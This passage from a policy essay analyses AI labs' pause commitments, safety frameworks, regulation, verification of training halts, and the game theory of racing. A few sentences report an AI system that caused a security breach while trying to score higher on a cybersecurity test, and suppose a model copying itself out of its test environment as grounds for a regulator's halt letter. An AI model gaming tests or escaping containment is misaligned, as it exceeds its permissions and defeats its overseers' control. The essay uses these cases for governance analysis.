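On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demanding safety standards for the most capable models are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

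An appendix keeps two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model," it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
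- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. Yet these are the situations in which competition is most likely to tempt a developer to cut corners. The first promise is also unusual in that a competitor can end the delay by catching up, even if the model is no safer than before.

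Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not show that they could really help someone make a weapon, and by the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible."

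These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the careful developer's presence at the frontier reduces the danger more than its contribution to the race increases it. Outsiders can't easily check this, and Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in believing it.

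### The charge of a broken promise

TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was dropping its flagship safety pledge. In the narrow sense, Anthropic amended the pledge before it required a pause, since the company was not known to have trained a model that the old policy forbade. It had always reserved the right to change the policy. Its board had to approve the new text, and the company published its reasons.

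Critics have a better argument based on the promise's purpose. In a footnote on measuring risk in the 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' catastrophically risky models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose such a risk, and explained that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The policy's only stated exception for a reckless rival was an extreme emergency. Version 3.0 lets ordinary competition excuse Anthropic from a delay, which is close to what the footnote ruled out.

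*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the independent AI policy research institute GovAI, also describes the earlier versions as committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. People who joined, funded or praised Anthropic because of that commitment can reasonably feel misled, even if the company followed its own procedure for changing it.

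Anthropic says its old policy forced it to develop classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The new policy relies more on public goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared," and on a risk report every three to six months. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met at least one goal almost three months early, finishing an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards in October 2026. But a company can meet many such goals without ever having to pause.

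### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April, after readers asked for clarification, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix did not require a pause. The addition does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the February conditions about competitors.

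Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and to veto the company's choice of reviewer, but the reviewer can only comment.

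The July version also changed the threshold for automating AI research. It is now crossed if AI replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, probably because of automation. If better algorithms and more computing power would normally improve training ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic specified that progress must actually speed up, so the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only made up for other obstacles that would have halved the pace.

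METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The public could not fully check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

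On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. On November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest model had probably not crossed the threshold.

Crossing a major threshold without adequate safeguards would have meant a pause under the 2023 approach, but under version 3.4 it probably triggers neither promise to delay. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow. Anthropic also has not announced that all its competitors have strong safeguards.

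### The six-week delay

Anthropic chose to delay its next model. On November 30 it announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improve.

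Anthropic's voluntary halt comes closer to stopping frontier training than anything the regulators in Ireland, Italy or California obtained. Like Meta in 2024, Anthropic postponed work that it had not started. It does not have to satisfy anyone outside the company to end the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the company as saying it will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

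The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 percent. A single day's share price is weak evidence of how much a delay harms a company, but a short delay may harm a leading developer less than the argument about competition implies.

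OpenAI has also stopped training without citing a pause commitment. In July 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach involving the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach arose from an AI system's attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Like Alaska Airlines and UPS, OpenAI stopped after an accident without needing a prior promise to do so.

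### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading American developers have made similar promises. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This promise is closer to Anthropic's original one than Anthropic's current policy is.

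OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other measures, if a model neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. The 2025 versions rely mainly on a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, and an internal body must approve it before deployment. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

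| Element | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests show danger before safeguards are ready | A highly capable model, and either a clear lead or careful competitors | High or Critical capability without adequate safeguards | A critical capability without an adequate safety case |
| What stops | Training, deployment or both | Development and deployment, as needed | Deployment at High; development too at Critical | Mainly deployment |
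| Who judges | Anthropic | Chief executive and a designated officer; sometimes the board and trust | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Release condition | Safeguards in place | A strong safety argument or loss of the lead; or precautions matching competitors' | Sufficient safeguards | An approved safety case |
| Who may change it | Board, after consulting the trust | Board, after consulting the trust | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |

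All three companies have made at least part of their promises depend on what competitors do. These clauses spare a company most of the disadvantage of stopping alone, but they may also leave each company waiting for another to stop first.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

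Much of the industry made this commitment to pause, which had no exception for cases where competitors were careless. But the companies set their own thresholds, judged their own models and faced no penalty for breaking the commitment. Several missed the deadline for publishing their frameworks, which was the easiest part to check. By METR's count, twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

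Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul promise, because it allows the company to proceed when risk across the industry is high, as long as it explains why. It is less clear whether the policy breaks the letter of the promise. A company that decides what counts as intolerable risk can count only the risk its own model adds to everyone else's, and almost any single model could then pass.

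### What could make a promise binding

Publishing a policy doesn't by itself let outsiders enforce it against the developer, but laws in California, New York and the European Union now give some of these policies legal force. General laws against deception may cover the rest.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. The law does not require the framework to include a promise to pause, and it does not let the state order a pause.

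SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its framework, provided it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer therefore breaks the law if it violates a promise still in its framework, but it may openly withdraw the promise. If Edison had been able to change the San Onofre letter this way, it could have restarted the reactors after publishing an explanation.

Companies can also choose which document to put their promises in. Anthropic addresses SB 53 and similar laws in its Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its separate Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so breaking the scaling policy would not automatically breach the legal duty to comply with the framework. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the binding document. SB 53 still forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere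 about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The law may also miss some of the most capable models, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier.

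New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawfare notes that the $500 million revenue condition, like the one in SB 53, is meant to spare smaller companies, although startups dispute that it does. Congress could still override both state laws.

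The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing a backstop power. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe.

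A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A signatory can revise its framework, but it must inform the Commission's AI Office, and the underlying duty in the Act still applies. This makes the European promise harder to rewrite than the Californian one. It is less clear whether the Commission could stop a US training run for a model that nobody had offered in Europe.

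Finally, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, including false promises to consumers. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order lasting up to twenty years and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Investors in a listed company such as Anthropic can also sue over misleading statements. Both routes work best against a company that never meant to keep its promise or secretly broke it, and are much weaker against one that sincerely promised to pause, then changed its mind and said so publicly.

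### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 of them asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. They asked for preparations for a future agreement between countries, not for an immediate slowdown or a promise from their employers.

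The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, uses "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a particular jurisdiction. Pacing could range from a brief delay to a long halt. The group suggests that domestic regulation might have to come before an international agreement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies with access like that of employees. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and let the government block training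 that is too risky.

Amodei's speed limit would require a company that has trained a significantly more powerful model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competition. Amodei says the period may grow.

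Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods absurdly short. He supposes that AI, once it is improving itself, might need six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous capabilities. In that case, these periods would add at most 84 days, and Amodei's proposed law would add 360 to 540. The real delay could be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. But even a short wait gives a company time to examine a model before relying on it, and a rule that sets a number of days is much easier to check than a promise to act when risks seem too high.

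Amodei does not want compliance with the new law to excuse companies from paying for harm they cause, and he thinks states should generally remain free to pass stricter rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. He is less convinced by Anthropic's broader strategy of competing at the frontier to raise standards, because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

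On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement between AI developers. According to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get," the companies would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would rise over time. The proposal resembles Anthropic's 2023 policy, except that it would bind the companies together, which addresses the worry about pausing alone.

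Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that all sides accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th of *N* words that actually appear, its perplexity is:

(*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *p<sub>N</sub>*)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower.

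Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan did not call for a promise or a law, but either would face this problem, because a limit on the wrong quantity could leave dangerous progress unchecked. Anthropic's earlier *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking other things, including how much AI research AI itself performs.

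### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's December article "AI leaders beg." The charge is that established companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Anthropic would have an obvious interest in such rules, and testing, audits and resident evaluators cost a small company about as much as a large one.

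The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A waiting period after each frontier model would mostly burden the companies that train frontier models, including Anthropic, and would give those behind them time to catch up. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as California and New York have done. But a power to block risky training could protect the leading companies if the government used it mainly against newcomers, and the leading companies' experts would probably help define what counts as risky.

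Other critics doubt that anyone will slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, published in June, one critic called a pause "literally impossible" and predicted that Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown three months later, but that commits him to little. None of the companies has yet accepted a limit that it cannot lift by itself.

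## Whether agreed halts can work for AI development

Operators of reactors, drug factories and aircraft have often stopped without an order, which suggests that AI developers could too. How far this argument from precedent carries depends on whether AI resembles those industries in the ways that matter. It rests on five premises:

1. A regulator could order the halt if the developer refused.
2. Outsiders can tell whether the activity has stopped.
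3. The parties have an agreed test for resuming.
4. Rivals stop too, or a developer can bear to stop alone.
5. The parties expect to deal with each other again.

| Premise | Reactors | Drug plants | Aircraft | AI deployment | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator could order the halt | Yes | Yes, usually through a court | Yes | In some places, for some products | No clear power in the United States |
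| Outsiders can tell | Yes | Yes, by inspection | Yes | Yes, for public products | Only with access to the company |
| Agreed test for resuming | Usually | Yes | Yes, once the FAA approves a method | Sometimes | No |
| Rivals stop, or stopping alone is bearable | Usually bearable | Bearable for large firms | An order stops every American operator of the type | Usually bearable | Disputed |
| The parties deal again | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless one breach wins the race |

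A halt can hold without one of these conditions. For example, Japan's airlines grounded their 787s while United kept flying the same model. But a training pause would have to hold without several of them at once.

### The power to order a halt

If a reactor operator refuses a halt, the NRC can order it, because nobody may run a reactor without its license. AI developers need no license to train a model, and recent American arrangements have not filled that gap. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating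 ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

A proposed federal framework would go further by requiring a government evaluation before each release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. A staff shortage at the agency would therefore not delay releases.

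Regulators can use powers they already have, as the Irish and Californian agencies did, when a deployed product uses personal data or drives on public roads. Those powers are much less useful for halting a training run whose only danger is what the model might be able to do.

Another reply is that the government could get the power quickly. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could require its companies to slow down today with little preparation. Some companies say they would welcome a decision from government. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, for example, argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. Congress might act fast after a frightening incident. Until it does, an American developer that refuses to pause its training has little reason to fear an order, and in the bargaining model described earlier it would agree only if refusing hurt it in other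 ways.

### Telling whether training has stopped

Anyone could see on a flight-tracking website that Western Global was still flying its MD-11s. It is harder to tell from outside whether a data center is training a new model, because its chips also draw power when they are answering customers' questions.

Switching off the chips would be easy to check but would shut down services that people rely on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could count the chips in each data center and ignore those with too few, or the wrong kind, for a large training run. But developers are getting better at splitting one run across many small sites.

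For the remaining data centers, an inspector could try to account for everything the chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scheme in which chips would issue receipts for their work without revealing its contents. If the receipts account for the data centers' full capacity and none is for forbidden training, the company has shown that no such training took place there. But even small gaps matter. If a company with 100,000 chips has receipts for 95 percent of their capacity over a month, the missing 5 percent is as much work as 5,000 chips could do in that month.

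The AI Futures Project proposes a cruder rule, which would require a company to use all its computing power to serve outside customers during a pause. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check compliance, though harsh penalties combined with whistleblower protection might be enough without auditors. A company could still prepare training data before the pause, or have a customer generate data and send it back, so the group would also make companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

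How much inspectors need to see depends on what the developer has promised. They can check a cap on the total computing power it owns with only its declarations and a search for undeclared data centers, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). To check that it has not done a certain kind of training, they must also examine how it used its development computers.

None of this stops researchers from finding better algorithms, which could let a company train a more powerful model as soon as the pause ends. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research itself, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and Scher thinks others may prove undesirable.

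Much of this work is about countries that distrust each other. A domestic regulator has an easier job because it can interview employees and put auditors inside the company. It could probably verify a pause in a large training run now if the developer cooperated. Verification would be much harder if the developer hid computers abroad, or if the agreement banned research.

### A test for resuming

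Nobody had fully explained the tube wear at San Onofre when the NRC wrote its letter, and there was no approved inspection for the MD-11 when the FAA grounded it. The parties were able to work out the details during the halts because engineers broadly agreed about what a sound tube or engine mount is.

AI researchers have no such agreement about what makes a frontier model safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, a developer that paused until it could prove its model safe might never resume, and one that expected this would not agree to pause.

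The AI Futures Project would replace proof with an estimate. Several independent assessors, each with an employee's access, would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and set a ceiling, for example a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. If three companies each operated at that ceiling, the combined risk would pass 40 percent in 17 months. The group contrasts its ceiling with the FAA's limit for an aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

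Such estimates would also be easy to dispute. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a government could press for higher ones to punish a company it disliked. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a regulator can guarantee both a risk ceiling and a date by which development will finish. A promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds for every rate of progress in safety research that the regulator can't rule out, so a regulator that knows less about that rate can guarantee less.

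A narrower test for resuming is more promising when a halt has a specific cause. Italy's regulator gave OpenAI a list of things to fix in ChatGPT, and OpenAI restored the service within four weeks. A developer that stopped because a model had escaped its test environment could likewise resume after finding out how the model escaped and closing the gap. Such a test doesn't help much if the reason for stopping is a general fear that models are becoming too capable.

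### Two developers deciding whether to pause

Developers usually cite rivals as their reason for not stopping. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and *T* is what a developer gets by continuing while the other pauses.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, *T* |
| A continues | *T*, 0 | 1, 1 |

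If *T* is 2, each developer does best by doing what the other does. When B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing; when B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A promise to pause is enough if each side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to keep it, because pausing then has the higher expected payoff.

If *T* is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. By continuing, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. A therefore continues even if it fully trusts B's promise to pause. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by pausing.

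With a penalty of 2 for continuing, A would get 2 by continuing alone and −1 by continuing alongside B, so A does better by pausing whatever B does. But if an inspector catches only some breaches, the expected penalty is smaller, and with these numbers the chance of getting caught has to be above 50 percent for pausing to remain better. The penalty must also be large compared with the value of a lead. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to give up its place at the frontier.

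The value of *T* depends on how much a lead is worth and how likely it is that continuing ends in a catastrophe that also ruins the leader. Suppose continuing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 after a catastrophe. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent values continuing alone at 4, and one that puts the chance at 60 percent values it at 2. With these numbers, the game changes when the estimated chance of catastrophe reaches 40 percent.

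Two developers in the same situation can therefore believe they are playing different games. One optimist is enough to prevent a pause, because it will continue whatever the other does, and a pessimist who expects this does better by continuing too.

Many people in the industry think that companies deciding whether to pause face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that each company can slow itself but none can slow the others, and that investors' money makes the problem worse. It cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed for years ahead. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, also accept that the problem is real, but think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that could have moved others to act.

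In Gan's model of three competing labs, based partly on the AI Futures Project's assumptions, racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and a common limit on research would cut that to 6 percent. If only one lab adopted the limit, the others would slow down somewhat, reducing the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50 percent to 35 percent. The risk would then fall to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the common limit achieves. The inputs are illustrative, so the difference between one lab adopting the limit and all of them adopting it matters more than any single figure.

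The evidence for an assurance game comes partly from what developers say. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute wrote that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to follow through. The AI researcher Gary Marcus doubts that Anthropic would. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, he says the company wants people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take" before it sells shares to the public.

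*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), adds theoretical support with a model of two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, much as in the assurance game. At high risk, racing is no longer stable.

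In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and sticks to it, so a lab that speeds up never faces a response. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms watch each other, and one that breaks away can expect its rival to chase it. Restraint is therefore more plausible the sooner developers can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while, as AI companies do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds something similar for firms that want to stop only if their rivals stop. When these firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first.

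History doesn't show whether AI labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause large training runs for six months, and no lab did. We would expect that in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in an assurance game if the labs didn't trust each other to pause.

The premise also allows for a developer that can tolerate pausing alone. If *T* is 2 and the payoff from pausing alone is 1.5 instead of 0, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The AI Futures Project's rule that paused companies must serve customers would raise the payoff from pausing alone, because those companies would keep earning money. Keeping the pause short would also raise it. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a leading developer can tolerate a short pause, but it is little evidence about a pause of a year.

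### Whether the parties will deal again

Drug companies and nuclear operators rarely fight their regulators in court, partly because they will need them again. Future dealings can also hold two rivals to a pause. Suppose the developers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each will pause only until the other breaks its promise. Cheating gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If each round counts for a fraction *w* of the one before, because the future is uncertain or the developer is impatient, keeping the promise is worthwhile when:

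2*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 1, or *w* ≥ 1/3

That is a low threshold, but it assumes that the rival notices cheating at once. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, *w* must be at least 0.58.

The objection is that the parties to an AI pause may not deal with each other many times. A developer that secretly automates its own research might get so far ahead that its rivals could never punish it for breaking the agreement. The prospect of future dealings would then not deter it, and the temptation to cheat would be greatest when the pause mattered most.

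*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long a rival has to respond if one of two countries secretly breaks an agreed pause. Computing power keeps growing while development is frozen, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a secret restart would bring results. In the paper's example, a country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but under six months after two years. Cooperation is worthwhile for both sides until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly month 32, while doubling it makes an agreement unworkable from the start. By comparison, the United States and China pause for five years in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario.

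These dates depend on assumed payoffs, but the underlying point probably applies to companies too. If a paused developer keeps buying chips, secretly restarting training gets easier as the months pass, whereas an idle reactor gets no easier to restart in secret. A long training pause would therefore need either monitoring that gets stricter over time or a limit on new computing power.

### Competition law

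If developers agreed to pause together so that none fell behind its rivals, they might break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under what is called the rule of reason. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without weighing its effects. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a joint pause could look like such an agreement.

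Safety might not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more sympathetically. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal promises of leniency.

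A developer that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. But the features that would make a joint pause credible, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

The antitrust risk may be smaller in practice. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, and he distinguishes limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output. In March 2026, White House official Ryan Baasch urged antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But his reason was that at least five frontier labs kept overtaking one another, which he called a blessing. Officials who share that view may disapprove of an agreement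 to halt development.

Congress could remove the doubt about whether agreed halts would violate antitrust law. An article in Lawfare suggests safe harbors for safety work, or an exemption like the one for companies that share cybersecurity information. A law that required developers to stop at a given threshold would be simpler still, because developers who obeyed it would not be conspiring. Airlines had this protection in November 2025, when an FAA directive grounded every U.S. MD-11, so they did not need to agree with each other to stop flying them.

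### A confirmatory letter for a training run

A regulator could adapt the NRC's letter to AI without involving a developer's competitors at all. Suppose a company finds that an unfinished model has tried to copy itself out of its test environment. A letter might contain these clauses:

1. **Reason.** The letter describes the incident, when the company discovered it, and the call in which its chief executive agreed to the steps below.
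2. **What stops.** By noon the next day, the company will stop training this model and any more capable one, and stop using the model for AI research. It may keep serving its released models and may test this one on isolated computers to find the cause.
3. **Checks.** Auditors chosen by the agency will have the access of senior employees. Each week the company will account for all its computing capacity.
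4. **Reports.** The company will write to the agency immediately if it understands these promises differently or cannot meet a date, at least ten days before it departs from any of them, and when it has finished.
5. **Release condition.** Training may resume once the company has explained the cause, its fix has passed tests designed by the auditors, and the agency has given written permission. The agency will answer within 45 business days and publish its reasons.
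6. **Breach.** The agency will publish any breach. It may demand an explanation under oath and may order the company to keep its promises.
7. **Signatures.** The head of the agency and the company's chief executive both sign. The letter is public, except for details that would help someone steal the model.

Most of this follows the NRC's manual, with three main changes. The chief executive signs because, without a law like section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, the company would have no duty to correct a letter that misstated its promises. The ten days' notice gives the agency time to respond before training restarts. The deadline for an answer, borrowed from the Med-Pharmex decree, protects the company from a slow regulator.

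The breach clause is weak because no American agency clearly has the power to issue the threatened order. A company that broke its promise would face bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit for deception. A developer covered by California's SB 53 could strengthen the letter by copying the letter's promises into its safety framework, but the law would still let the developer rewrite the framework and resume training.

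The closest published proposal is the AI Futures Project's temporary pause, which the group sees as a stopgap until the government has better rules ready. The government would require all frontier developers to pause, including rivals that would be free to catch up if a letter halted only one company.

### A decree with a letter shutdown clause

A consent decree would fix the weak breach clause. A developer would settle a lawsuit by accepting a court order that allowed a regulator to stop its training by sending a letter, on the same terms as the FDA's shutdown clause. The evaluator in the proposed federal framework would have no comparable power.

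A consent decree settles a lawsuit, so the government would first need grounds to sue a developer. California's attorney general could sue a developer that violated its own framework, and the Federal Trade Commission could sue one that deceived its customers. The settlement could require more than either law does, as Philips's did. But drug companies sign because the FDA nearly always wins in court. No prosecutor has that record against AI developers, and a developer might reasonably risk a fine rather than give a regulator control of its training.

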